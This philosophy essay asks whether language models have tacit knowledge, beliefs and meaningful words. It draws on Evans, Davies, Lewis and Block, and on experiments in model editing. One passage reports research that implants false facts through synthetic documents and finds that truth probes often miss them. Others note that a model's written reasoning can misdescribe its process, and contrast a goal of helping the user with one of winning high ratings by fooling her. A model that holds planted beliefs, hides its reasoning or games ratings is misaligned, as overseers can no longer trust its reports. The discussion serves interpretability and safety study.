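Evans defined tacit knowledge in terms of dispositions. A speaker tacitly knows that "a" denotes John if, when she hears "a" joined to any predicate she tacitly understands, she is disposed to judge the sentence to be true if and only if John meets the predicate's condition. By a disposition he meant an underlying state that causes the judgements, not just the pattern in them. Tacit knowledge of T2 therefore requires twenty such states. Two of them are involved in judging each sentence, and each state is involved in judging ten sentences.

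He did not think these states were beliefs, and he compared them to the state of a rat that has fallen sick from some food and avoids it afterwards. We might casually say the rat believes the food is poisonous, but this "belief" only leads it to avoid the food. A woman who believes a substance is poisonous may avoid it, keep it away from her family, poison them with it, take small daily doses to build up resistance, or take enough to get out of an obligation, depending on what else she believes and wants. Ann's state for "a" is more like the rat's. It helps her work out what sentences containing "a" mean, and no change in her desires would give it any other use.

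Wright suspects that this argument decisively rules out treating a speaker's grasp of the axioms as real belief, and *Tacit Knowledge* (1997) reviews a set of arguments for the same conclusion. The philosopher Martin Davies, who developed Evans's account, adds that tacit knowledge is inaccessible to consciousness and isolated from the speaker's other knowledge. Saying that a language model "knows" something in this sense therefore credits it with less than a propositional attitude.

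### Wright's objections

Wright accepts that evidence about learning and loss would be significant, but he doubts that it supports T2. Someone could keep T1 and add that a single physical state helps to explain Ann's competence with every sentence containing "a". They would then have stated the causal facts without saying anything about "a" denoting John, so it is unclear why we should describe the state as knowledge of what "a" denotes.

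Interpretability researchers face this question whenever they use a that-clause to describe a direction in activation space, and I think it has an answer in Ann's case.

Suppose we teach Ann an eleventh predicate, "P", meaning "is tall". T2 predicts that she will immediately understand "Pa" to mean that John is tall. T1 makes no prediction about "Pa", and adding that some state will be involved doesn't help. To predict how Ann will understand the new sentence, we have to say what that state contributes, and once we say that it contributes John to the sentence's meaning, we have more or less written the axiom of T2. The semantic description is useful because it covers untested cases.

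Another objection is that T2 has twenty-one axioms, but Evans asks for only twenty states. No state corresponds to the axiom for combining names with predicates, although T2 yields no theorems about sentences without it. On Evans's account, Ann needs no such state, because her dispositions for names and predicates already lead her to combine them correctly. Wright concludes that Evans has not explained what the axioms of T2 describe. He also objects that Evans's account is circular, since it explains knowledge of a name through knowledge of predicates, and vice versa. He grants that our ordinary idea of understanding a word has the same feature, but he thinks the definition of a disposition should avoid it.

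Wright's own proposal starts from homing pigeons. To explain how a pigeon finds its way home, we could write a program that takes in what the bird can sense and outputs a direction to fly, and then ask how the bird's body carries the program out. We need not suppose that the pigeon believes the program. The program's lines don't each need their own physical state either, so this approach suits neural networks that spread information over many units better than Evans's does. But it requires an account of what it is for a system to "embody" information, and Wright admits that this urgently needs clarifying. *Tacit Knowledge* argues that his proposal presupposes what Davies calls the mirror constraint, which is roughly that the derivations in a theory of meaning should share axioms where the speaker's abilities share causes.

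### Davies's conditions, and why he thought networks failed them

In 1990 Davies turned from speakers to neural networks. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, presents Davies's account as a middle way between explicit knowledge of a rule and mere conformity to it. A system has explicit knowledge if it stores the rule and looks it up, as an old-fashioned expert system does. It merely conforms if its outputs match the rule. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs might conform both to a rule about ears and to a rule about pupils, regardless of how it works inside.

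Davies requires more than conformity and sets three conditions. Semantic description means we can describe the system's inputs and outputs as representing something. Causal systematicity means that when several transitions from input to output share a pattern of meaning, a single component in the system helps to cause all of them. Ann meets this condition for the sentences about John, but Ben does not. Syntactic structure, which here has nothing to do with grammar, means that inputs that share a meaning also share a physical property that determines how the system processes them. Without such a property, nothing would reliably send all the relevant inputs to the same component.

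Davies thought neural networks failed this last condition. A symbolic program uses the same symbol for coffee everywhere, but a network with distributed representations uses a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern for "coffee" differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". If no single property is common to all the patterns, the network may process them by different routes, so Davies concluded that it could not be causally systematic.

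### Budding's case for language models

Budding keeps the conditions of semantic description and causal systematicity but weakens the condition of syntactic structure. She argues that language models meet all three conditions after this change, and that some models probably have tacit knowledge.

On semantic description, Budding points out that a language model's inputs and outputs are strings of words, which conventionally refer to things. That satisfies Davies, who requires only that an observer can describe them this way, but it does not show that the model itself means anything by them. In Evans's example, Ann's tacit knowledge was about what words mean, whereas Budding's main example, a model that continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", concerns a fact about a building. A model could have the wrong city for the tower and still understand "Eiffel Tower", "is in" and "Paris",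 so evidence about stored facts is at best indirect evidence that a model knows a theory of meaning.

She replaces syntactic structure with nearness between vectors. Language models give similar words similar vectors, and she suggests that this lets them recognise related inputs and process them alike, even though the vectors are not identical. She concedes too much to Davies in one respect. The table that assigns each token its first vector ignores the surrounding text, so "coffee" starts with the same vector in both phrases, apart from any positional information a model adds. Davies's original condition therefore holds at the input for sentences that share a word.

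The argument is weaker when it relies on vectors being near each other, as it must once attention has mixed in the context, and also for sentences that share a meaning but not their words, such as one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the iron tower on the Champ de Mars. The vectors for Paris and Berlin are presumably quite near each other too, yet the model has to distinguish the two cities. Nearness may make common processing likely, but it can't guarantee it. Budding acknowledges that it is difficult to confirm that the pathways are the same, and she relies on experiments that intervene on the model, so her case depends on causal systematicity.

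### Changing one fact

Kevin Meng and colleagues ran the experiments in 2022, and Budding describes them in detail. They were designed to find where a model stores the information that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Using a method called causal tracing, the researchers corrupted the model's activations until it no longer gave the right answer, then restored the original values a few at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Feed-forward networks in the middle layers mattered most.

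Meng and colleagues then tried to change the fact. They treated the second matrix of a feed-forward network, W, as a kind of memory that turns a "key" vector k into a "value" vector v = Wk. Here the key is the vector that the network computes at the last token of the subject ("Tower"), and the value carries information about the subject. To make the key k* produce a new value v*, one that leads the model to answer "Rome", one can change the matrix as follows:

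W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)uᵀ, where uᵀk* = 1

The new matrix gives W′k* = v*, as intended. For any other key k, the output shifts by (uᵀk)(v* − Wk*), which is close to zero when uᵀk is close to zero. The edit therefore affects inputs whose keys resemble k* in the direction u and leaves most others nearly unchanged.

This is very close to Evans's test of revision. If one state underlies all the model's answers about where the tower is, changing that state should change all of those answers and nothing else. Budding reports that the edits carried over well to paraphrases and had fairly little effect on unrelated facts. After an edit that moved the tower to Berlin, the model wrote that one passes the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. She takes this as preliminary evidence that the edited component is a common cause of the kind Davies requires.

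The evidence is real but limited. Most paraphrases of a sentence about the Eiffel Tower still contain the words "Eiffel Tower", so they produce similar keys at the same place, and we would expect an edit there to affect them too. The prompt "A famous landmark in Rome is the" is a harder test because it runs the other way, from the city to the landmark. It does not contain "Tower", so nothing in it produces the key the edit depends on. Meng and colleagues acknowledged that their edits worked in only one direction and that changing a fact in both directions took two edits.

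This failure is informative for Evans's purposes. Anyone who believes the proposition that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome can start from the tower or from the city. If a model needs a separate edit for each direction, then each edit changed something more like a rule for getting from one name to another than a grasp of the proposition, and describing the edited state with a that-clause would attribute too much to it.

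When Peter Hase and colleagues repeated the work in 2023, they found that edits in other places succeeded about as well as edits at the locations identified by causal tracing. A successful edit therefore shows that a component can control the answer, but not that the original fact was stored there. Budding suggests that a fact may be spread over several layers, perhaps with duplicates, and notes that the model studied, GPT-J, was an early one.

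### Implanting a fact and looking for its consequences

Paraphrases are an easy test because they repeat the fact. A belief should also affect what someone concludes about other things. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) examined this by implanting false facts in language models. They measured how far these facts behave like ones the models learned in their original training, which they call belief depth.

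They used 24 false facts in four groups. The first group concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025. The second contained conceivable claims about earlier events. The third contained technical errors that sound plausible, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane, and the fourth contained egregious errors, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. For each fact, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true.

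They compared three ways of implanting the facts, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The first was a persuasive prompt, the best of 20 written by another model. The second was AlphaEdit, which makes targeted changes to the model's weights, as Meng's method does. They gave it the description one clause at a time. The third was synthetic document finetuning, which trains the model further on invented articles, textbooks and papers that treat the fact as true. They used 40,000 invented documents per fact, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages to keep the model from bringing the fact up everywhere.

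One of the false facts was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Slocum and colleagues asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers left out answers that didn't clearly fit either. Prompting and document training both changed answers several steps removed from the fact. For example, a model trained on the false law of gravity gave different estimates of the chance of finding planets around other stars. AlphaEdit often implanted one aspect of a fact without the rest.

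Document training appears to pass Evans's revision test, which surgical editing fails, but the two interventions differ. To revise Ann's understanding of "a", we change one thing and see whether her understanding of nine other sentences changes too. The invented documents gave the model thousands of passages to learn from, based on a description that already included some of the fact's implications, so the model may have read some of what it appears to infer. Ben could also pass a revision test if we retaught him every sentence. The result for facts about recent events should be interpreted with particular care, because the unaltered model already tended to favour the false versions.

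AlphaEdit's failure also has two possible explanations. The information about baking temperatures may be spread over many partly separate states, so that no small edit could change it all, or there may be a common state that AlphaEdit misses. Evans's account holds only if the second explanation is true, but Wright's is compatible with the first because he never required one state for each axiom.

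### When the fact comes under pressure

Slocum and colleagues also tested whether the models would give up the false facts implanted in them. They told a model that its training had included something false and asked it to answer from first principles, had it look for errors in a text that stated the false fact, and had another model argue against it over four turns. Prompted models often gave up the false fact, while models trained on documents mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the opposing model, though they kept egregious facts less reliably.

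The contrast fits Chalmers's view that a network's lasting attitudes are in its weights, because a prompt changes the activations but not the weights. It also shows why repeating a claim, or even acting on it, can be poor evidence that a model would keep making it when questioned.

More reasoning made little difference. In a further experiment with six facts and a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, the researchers varied how long the model thought before answering, up to about 1,200 tokens. In one case the model recalled that 350°F is the usual advice for cakes, weighed the two temperatures, and chose 450°F anyway. This may not show conviction, since the researchers hypothesise that current training gives models little incentive to criticise what they already hold. Models also rarely reversed conclusions reached early in their reasoning.

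The probe results are harder to reconcile with the models' behaviour. Slocum and colleagues trained probes to separate true statements from false ones on general knowledge, then applied them to the implanted facts. For most facts except the egregious ones, the probes classified the false version as true and the true version as false. This happened after both prompting and document training, although the prompted models often abandoned the fact when challenged. Such a probe's reading therefore does not predict whether a model will maintain a claim when challenged.

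In a stricter test, the researchers looked for any direction that would separate implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and included 20 other facts that they had not implanted. They then trained probes on 59 of the 60 topics and tested them on the remaining one. The probes identified most of the falsehoods, but missed all the document-trained facts about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Even the probes' successes don't show that the model disbelieved the facts, because the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the researchers suspect that the probes picked up on this.

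Evans did not use the word "belief" for states that, like the rat's, serve a single purpose. The implanted baking temperature serves several, since it turns up in code, recipes, budgets and arguments. In that respect it is closer to the woman's belief about poison than to Ann's state for "a", and "tacit knowledge" may be too weak a term for it. But all these purposes came from the researchers' prompts, and the experiments did not vary the model's goals while holding the fact fixed, as Evans's comparison requires.

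One model, implanted with the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, used the law to solve physics problems. But when researchers gave it a text stating the law and asked what was wrong, it correctly identified the law as false. A person who did this might have been playing along when she solved the problems, or might have failed to connect two things she knew. In the model, separate states governing calculation and criticism would explain both answers, much as Ben's separate states explain how he can lose one sentence about John and keep the next. Neither "it believes that gravity follows an inverse cube law" nor "it believes that gravity does not" describes what the model does across both tasks.

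## Interpreting a system from its behaviour or from its whole mechanism

If a model uses an inverse cube law of gravity to solve problems but marks the same law as false, it is hard to tell what it believes about gravity by considering that belief alone. An interpreter could instead look for the whole set of beliefs, desires and meanings that makes best sense of everything the model does, and attribute to the model whatever beliefs about gravity that set includes. Philosophers call this radical interpretation when the interpreter starts without assuming any of the model's beliefs, desires or meanings. They disagree about what evidence the interpreter may use and whether this method ever leads to a single answer.

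### Three bodies of evidence

Quine imagined a translator who knows nothing of the local language. A rabbit runs past and someone says "Gavagai". The translator guesses that this means "Lo, a rabbit", then points at other rabbits and at an owl, asks "Gavagai?" and notes whether the speaker assents. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Quine thought that such dispositions to assent and dissent were all the evidence for meaning and also all there was to it. "Lo, an undetached rabbit part" fits these dispositions just as well, since wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of one. Quine held that no further fact makes either translation the right one.

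Donald Davidson rejected Quine's behaviourism but still relied on what speakers say and when. He assumed that the interpreter knows which sentences a speaker holds true, for instance that she holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining near her. She holds it true partly because of what the words mean and partly because of what she believes about the weather, so the interpreter has to work out both together. Davidson's *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) rules out detailed information about the speaker's beliefs and intentions as evidence. Daniel Dennett's similar "intentional stance" treats a system as a rational agent and credits it with the beliefs and desires that best explain its behaviour.

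Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, allows far more evidence. He imagines that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, including his particles, his history and what he would do in other circumstances, and want to know him as a person. From the physical facts, we are to "solve for the rest", which includes Karl's beliefs and desires, expressed in his language and in ours, and the meanings of his sentences. Lewis wanted to know how the physical facts determine the facts about Karl's mind. He was not suggesting that anyone try to collect all the physical facts, which would be impossible. He assumed that two physically identical Karls must have the same beliefs.

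Chalmers replaces the physical facts with computational ones, which for a neural network are its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history. Researchers can obtain nearly all of these in practice. The computational facts leave out some of what Lewis included, such as the make of chip a model runs on, but it would be odd if a model's beliefs changed with the chip while its weights and activations stayed the same.

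Chalmers also adds facts about the environment, because many philosophers think content depends on them. In Hilary Putnam's example, people on a distant planet use "water" for a liquid that looks like water but is chemically different, so their word refers to that liquid even if their heads are just like ours. When the interpreter lacks such facts, Chalmers suggests using a description like "the clear liquid around here" instead.

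### Principles that narrow the choice

A chess program that moves its queen may want to win and believe that the move wins, or it may want to lose and believe that the move loses. Both interpretations fit the belief-desire-action principle, that a system acts in ways it believes will bring about what it desires. Chalmers thinks this principle is plausibly part of what it is to believe and desire.

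Lewis states the principle more exactly. Of the things Karl could do, the one he does should have the highest expected utility by the credences and desires that we ascribe to him. In a simple form, the expected utility of an act a is

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) U(o)

where P(o | a) is his credence that outcome o will follow if he does a, U(o) is how much he values that outcome, and the sum runs over all the outcomes. If the chess program values a win at 1 and a loss at 0, and has a credence of 0.8 that the queen move wins, the move scores 0.8. If it values a loss at 1 and a win at 0, and has a credence of 0.8 that the move loses, the move also scores 0.8. The formula can't separate the two interpretations.

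Under Lewis's Principle of Charity, we credit Karl, the person being interpreted, with the beliefs and desires that we would have had in his place, so far as the other evidence allows. A program trained on thousands of games has had every reason to learn which moves win, so we should not interpret it as wrong about nearly all of them. We should also attribute to Karl the mistakes we would have made on his evidence. Lewis adds that training can alter someone's tastes, and that Karl may or may not have learned to like raw eel.

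Charity about desires is risky when the system is an AI. Safety researchers inspect models because a model's goals may differ from ours, and an interpreter who starts by assuming decent goals may explain away signs of bad ones. Lewis's allowance for training is the right correction in principle, but to apply it the interpreter would need to know what goals a given course of training produces, which is much of what she is trying to find out.

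One of Lewis's six constraints, the Manifestation Principle, resembles Dummett's requirement but is weaker. Under this principle, Karl's beliefs should normally be evident in what he is disposed to say, unless he has some special reason for deception or secrecy. Unlike Dummett, who put the use of language first, Lewis prefers a method in which the interpreter starts by working out what Karl believes and wants from all his behaviour, treating speech as just more behaviour. She then works out what his sentences mean from his attitudes to speaking, such as a desire not to shout "Lion!" unless there is a lion. It follows from these two steps that his beliefs will normally show in his speech, so the Manifestation Principle is redundant in this method.

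Lewis's order suits Karl better than a chatbot, because nearly everything a chatbot does is text. An interpreter who can't yet assume that "Paris" refers to Paris could explain all of a model's outputs by saying that it wants to produce likely tokens and believes that "Paris" is one. Chalmers finds it tricky to say whether a language model's attitudes are mainly about words or also about the world, but he thinks models can represent at least the structure of the world outside text. The interpretation about tokens would explain the same outputs, so an interpreter who prefers Chalmers's answer needs evidence from inside the model or a principle that favours beliefs about the world.

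### A log of thoughts

Chalmers calls his long-term aim thought logging. A separate program would take in the computational facts about an AI system and list its propositional attitudes as they change. His own illustration comes from a game of chess. A log for an assistant that books train tickets might contain these entries:

- Goal: the user reaches Leeds before noon.
- Judgement (credence 0.9): the 9:15 train arrives at 11:40.
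- Goal: I book a seat on the 9:15.
- Action: I book a seat on the 9:15.

No log could be complete, because someone who believes that p arguably also believes that p or q, for every q. Chalmers would therefore log only the attitudes that are active or most significant, or let users search for particular ones. He would like later versions to also record which attitudes were the system's reasons for others, and which mechanisms produced them. Each entry needs a sentence to specify the proposition, but he allows that a system may have attitudes that no existing sentence expresses. Interpreters would have to invent a notation for these.

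Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text already looks like a log. Chalmers warns that it often misdescribes the process that produced the answer and leaves out important attitudes. An interpreter has to treat it as more behaviour to explain and cannot simply copy it into the log.

### Swapping two cities

Suppose a log contains the judgement that Rome is in Italy. Davidson, like Quine, accepted an argument that a different log would fit the evidence equally well.

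A language might have two names, "Rome" and "Oslo", and two predicates, "is in Italy" and "is in Norway". On the swapped interpretation, "Rome" refers to Oslo and "Oslo" refers to Rome, and each predicate is true of one city when the other is in the country named.

| Sentence | Ordinary interpretation | Swapped interpretation | Truth value on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Rome is in Italy" | Rome is in Italy | Oslo's partner is in Italy | True |
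| "Rome is in Norway" | Rome is in Norway | Oslo's partner is in Norway | False |
| "Oslo is in Italy" | Oslo is in Italy | Rome's partner is in Italy | False |
| "Oslo is in Norway" | Oslo is in Norway | Rome's partner is in Norway | True |

The same method works for any number of objects. Let π be a permutation, which pairs each object x with an object π(x) and uses every object exactly once. If a name used to refer to x, let it refer to π(x), and let each predicate apply to π(x) exactly when it used to apply to x. Every sentence then keeps its truth value, including sentences built with "not" or "and". The two interpretations would still agree if the facts changed. If Norway annexed Rome, "Rome is in Norway" would become true on both, so we can't find out which interpretation is correct by watching when people assert the sentence. In Davidson's version, "Rome" refers to an area 100 miles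 south of Rome, and the predicates shift to match.

Lewis conceded that the truth conditions of whole sentences do not fix what their parts refer to. Whether this matters for belief depends on what propositions are. If a proposition is just the set of possible situations in which it is true, "Rome is in Italy" expresses the same proposition on both interpretations, so a speaker who accepts the sentence has the same belief on both. If propositions are built from concepts, she has a thought about Rome on one interpretation and a thought about Oslo on the other.

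Another of Davidson's cases affects beliefs on either view of propositions. Someone calls emeralds "blue". She may mean green by "blue" and be right about emeralds, or she may mean blue and be wrong. Davidson thought that an interpreter could choose either reading, provided the interpreter kept to it. But the speaker's other sentences will usually favour one reading. If she also calls a clear sky "blue", translating the word as "green" makes her wrong about the sky. Likewise, if a model gives 450°F as the temperature for baking cakes, we could interpret it as correct by taking its "450" to mean 350, but then much of its arithmetic would be wrong.

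Lewis also accepted an indeterminacy of compromise, which arises when no interpretation satisfies all the constraints and several imperfect ones balance them differently. His example is the confused desires of a compulsive thief, and the model with two attitudes to the inverse cube law is similar. But he refused to accept that two interpretations could satisfy every constraint perfectly and still disagree about someone's beliefs, desires or truth conditions. He fairly called this a credo, since he had decided in advance how to explain away any counterexample. A proof that such disagreement was possible under the known constraints, he wrote, would show that we had not yet found all of them.

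### What inspection can settle

Evidence from inside a system can settle some of these questions. In the case of Ann and Ben, it shows whether a single state is involved in all the sentences about John, and so whether the speaker has any internal state that a name's reference could attach to. It might also show whether the model with the inverse cube law has separate states for calculation and criticism, but it would not show which of them contains the model's real belief.

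Internal evidence does not rule out the interpretation that swaps the cities. Suppose researchers found one vector for Rome, one for Oslo and one for each predicate, and traced every causal link between them. They could exchange the labels on the two city vectors and adjust the predicates' labels to match. The causal links would be unchanged and every entry in the relabelled log would keep its truth value, so what the vectors refer to would be as indeterminate as what the words refer to.

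A 2026 conference abstract, *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, turns this into an objection to thought logging. If several incompatible sets of attitudes can satisfy every constraint, there may be no unique sequence of beliefs and desires to recover, and the log's contents will depend on the interpreter's earlier choices. The abstract concludes that we must either give up interpretivism, the view that a system's attitudes are those the best interpretation assigns to it, or defend constraints strict enough to produce one answer. It gives no example of an agent with two equally good logs that differ in some important way.

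One could reply by adding a causal constraint. People who had dealings with Rome wrote about it, and their texts shaped the model's vector for "Rome", while Oslo had little to do with shaping it. A defender of the swap can answer that a vector refers to whatever the swap pairs with the thing that shaped it, in this case Oslo. That rule is perverse, but rejecting it takes a principle about which causal relations matter, which the causal facts do not supply.

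Naturalness may help us choose between interpretations that fit the same data. Lewis proposed in later work that an interpretation is better if the things and properties it assigns are less contrived, so assigning the property of being in Italy is preferable to assigning that of having a partner in Italy. Scientists choose between theories in a similar way, and the proposal seems reasonable for Karl. With a neural network, however, an interpreter risks counting whatever has a short English name as natural and overlooking a category that the network uses and we do not.

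Davidson preferred to tolerate the indeterminacy. An object's temperature is real even though it can be given as 20 degrees Celsius or 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts Davidson's position with Quine's view that there is no fact about meaning to get right. Tolerance is the best reply when a rule converts one log into the other and both lead to the same predictions, as with Rome and Oslo.

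It would be wrong to treat two logs as equally correct if one contained the goal of helping the user and the other the goal of getting a high rating from her. These goals require different actions when the user is easy to fool, so an experiment could distinguish them. Most differences that matter to a safety team can probably be tested in this way, so indeterminacy is a smaller problem for thought logging than ignorance.

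### The same conversation from a tape

Dummett wrote in 1976 that if a robot behaved in all the ways essential to a speaker, we could credit it with implicit knowledge of a theory of meaning as rightly as we credit a human being, even if it worked quite differently inside. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block quotes this remark and describes a machine that seems to refute it.

Block imagines a machine that can respond sensibly for an hour whatever anyone types. The number of conversations two people could type in that time is enormous but finite. A team of programmers picks out all those in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give, and records them on tape. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second line. After the person's next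 sentence, it searches for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. Block concludes that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply.

Block was writing about intelligence, by which he meant having thought or reason at all, but his example also bears on content. If the machine types "Rome is in Italy", it will then defend the claim and correct people who deny it. On the constitutive reading of Dummett's requirement, the machine and Aunt Bertha grasp the same content if they would use the sentence in the same ways, but it is very hard to believe that the machine grasps anything.

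The machine could not exist in practice. Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and 100 sentences per hour, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible hour-long conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that a claim about what intelligence is must hold in every possible case, including impractical ones.

Someone might also object that the machine runs out of replies after an hour, whereas Aunt Bertha could carry on. Block points out that people die too, and that the programmers could prepare for a test of any fixed length. We may insist that Aunt Bertha could continue forever under ideal conditions, but to describe those conditions we have to mention her memory and her capacity for language, and then we are no longer talking only about behaviour.

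A defender of Dummett could say that using a sentence involves treating some things as reasons for it. The machine prints reasons, but nothing in it connects them with the claims they support. This is a good account of what is missing, but it describes the machine's insides, so a defender who relies on it has to give up the remark about the robot. The evidential reading avoids this problem because it allows the machine's conversation to be good evidence of understanding, though misleading, for anyone who did not know about the tape.

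Lewis's physical facts include the tape, but this may not be enough to exclude the machine. His constraints relate beliefs, desires and meanings to one another, to sensory input and to behaviour. He might argue that the machine has never had evidence about Rome, but Block extends the example to a robot that has senses and a recorded response to every possible history of stimulation. An interpretation that treats the robot as a person could satisfy most of Lewis's constraints. Giving the interpreter all the facts about the mechanism makes a difference only if some constraint depends on them.

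Block suggests a modest constraint of this kind, which excludes only certain ways of processing information, such as looking up replies that somebody else composed. Requiring every thinker to process information as we do would unfairly exclude Martians with unfamiliar brains.

Language models are not machines of Block's kind, since no set of weights could store 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, but they can memorise answers on a smaller scale. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe an experiment in which Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a network on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where nine plus five is two. At first the network got all the training problems right but did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training data it solved the new ones too, having replaced its memorised answers with a general method. Its answers to the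 training problems had not changed, so only its answers to the new problems revealed the change in method.

The Othello network passed a similar test. Every game starts with one of four moves. Researchers removed all the games that began with one of these moves from the training data, and the network still played those games equally well. So for systems that people can actually build, behaviour on cases that training did not cover tends to show whether the system looks up answers or works them out.

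### Language models under two theories of belief

Whether language models have beliefs depends partly on whether beliefs require anything in particular inside the believer. Goldstein and Levinstein compare interpretivism, which they call interpretationism, with representationalism. Interpretivists ask only whether beliefs and desires best explain sufficiently complex behaviour. Representationalists also require an internal state that represents the proposition and has the causal role of a belief.

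Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a model that can only write may still do enough for an interpretivist to explain, since a person who could act only by typing could still have beliefs and desires. They cite experiments by Mei and colleagues with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and neither player gets anything if the other rejects the proposal. ChatGPT-3 tended to make more generous proposals if it had already played as the responder. ChatGPT-4 tended to ask for less as the responder after it had played as the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein see signs of strategic thinking here, but the results would look much the same if earlier text in the conversation had simply influenced the models' output.

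This matters because they regard instability as potentially the most serious threat to the claim that language models have beliefs. Murray Shanahan and others have pointed out that slightly rewording a question can change a model's behaviour a great deal. If a model defends a claim under one wording and denies it under another, neither believing the claim nor believing its opposite explains both answers. Chalmers would say that such a model lacks a stable belief on the matter, and he compares this to what Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing" in people. He does not think this counts against all the model's beliefs, since it answers many other questions consistently.

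Goldstein and Levinstein consider two replies. The first is that each conversation produces a separate agent, so a model that writes poetry on Monday and plays chess on Tuesday is two agents with different goals. This fits the behaviour within each conversation, but it can't easily explain Slocum and colleagues' finding that false facts implanted by further training turned up across many different tasks. Treating each conversation as a separate agent also discards evidence that an interpreter would want. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, admitted that he had stated his problem too individualistically, as if Karl were a unique being. Conversations run from the same weights are not unique, and what a state does in thousands of them is evidence about what it represents in the next.

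The other reply is that the model's beliefs may stay the same while it says different things to different people in pursuit of one steady goal, such as pleasing the user. But almost any output could be an attempt to please somebody, so this hypothesis predicts very little unless the interpreter can say in advance what the model believes and whom it is trying to please.

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) is more confident, at least about language agents, which use a language model to plan and act. It concludes that these agents are predicted to have beliefs and desires by every viable interpretivist theory and every viable theory that treats these attitudes as simply dispositions to behave and think in certain ways. The conclusion does not extend to theories that require consciousness. On Schwitzgebel's view, a system without conscious experience could be at most a borderline believer.

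Much of this debate grew out of a different question, whether the text that models produce means anything. Goldstein and Levinstein cite Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who argue that some of this text can be meaningful only if the models are genuine speakers. An interpretivist could accept that models are genuine speakers without finding any particular state inside them.

Goldstein and Levinstein think that representationalists are better placed to reach a verdict, because researchers can examine everything inside a language model but have much less behavioural evidence about models than about people. They accept that models have internal states that can be true or false of the world. They leave open whether any of these states are beliefs, since a belief must guide behaviour stably, and so the problem of instability arises again.

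A representationalist can look inside a model to test whether its beliefs stay the same while its answers vary. Researchers could ask the same question in many wordings and check whether a state that represents the answer stays constant when the output changes. If it does, and if changing that state also changes the model's plans and inferences, the varying answers look like misreports of a steady belief. If the state varies along with the answers, the model probably has no settled belief.

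## Whether a language model's outputs count as linguistic practice

Anyone who calls a model's answer a misreport assumes that the model was reporting something. Dummett's requirement rests on a similar assumption, since it concerns speakers who assert things to one another, ask for reasons and accept corrections. A language model's sentences look like contributions to this practice, but philosophers disagree about whether the sentences mean anything and whether the model means anything by them.

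### Ants, an octopus and a logic student

Suppose ants crossing a beach happen to leave a trail that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends a friend the same sentence. Luke has said something false about Peano, because Gödel proved this, but the ants have said nothing about anyone. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, adapt this contrast from Putnam and ask whether a language model's sentences are more like Luke's message or the ants' trail.

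Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave a well-known argument for the pessimistic answer in 2020. In Koch's retelling in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, a superintelligent octopus learns English by eavesdropping on people on land. It might come to use "coconut" just as they do, but it has never been on land and cannot connect the word with coconuts. A model that has learned only from text seems to be in the same position.

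Mandelkern and Linzen reply that Luke is not much better off. Suppose he had never heard of Peano until he read that one false sentence. His only substantive belief about Peano is then true of Gödel and false of Peano. His message is still about Peano, because he picked up the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. This is Saul Kripke's causal theory of reference. Likewise, many people cannot tell an elm from a beech, but one who points at an elm and says "This is a beech" has still said something false about beeches. If reference needs so little knowledge, a model's lack of experience does not rule it out. The strings in its training data also have histories that lead back to Peano and to beeches.

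This removes an objection, but as Mandelkern and Linzen acknowledge, it does not show that a model belongs to the community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano. They imagine Izzy, isolated from birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a screen for exchanging text, who learns to write "Get me out of here!" Most people would count Izzy as a speaker. But Izzy is human, and we assume that he wants to get out, whereas a sceptic would doubt that a model writing the same words wanted to.

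### Twin Earth, and wide and narrow content

Putnam's Twin Earth example shows that what a word refers to can depend on its history. On Twin Earth, a distant planet, the liquid people call "water" is XYZ, not H₂O. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, a speaker on Earth and her double on Twin Earth associated all the same descriptions with "water" and drew the same inferences from it. Yet the Earth speaker's word referred to H₂O and her double's to XYZ, because those were the liquids people on each planet had been talking about.

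Philosophers call content wide if it depends on a speaker's surroundings, and narrow if any exact duplicate of the speaker would share it. When the two speakers say "Water is wet", the wide contents differ but the narrow content is the same. The two speakers could not be exact duplicates if they were human, because human bodies are mostly water, but two language models could be. Suppose people on each planet train a model on texts written before the discovery of chemistry, the texts match letter for letter, and both training runs start from the same random numbers. The two models will have identical weights and compute identical activations, but according to the causal theory, their words for water refer to different liquids.

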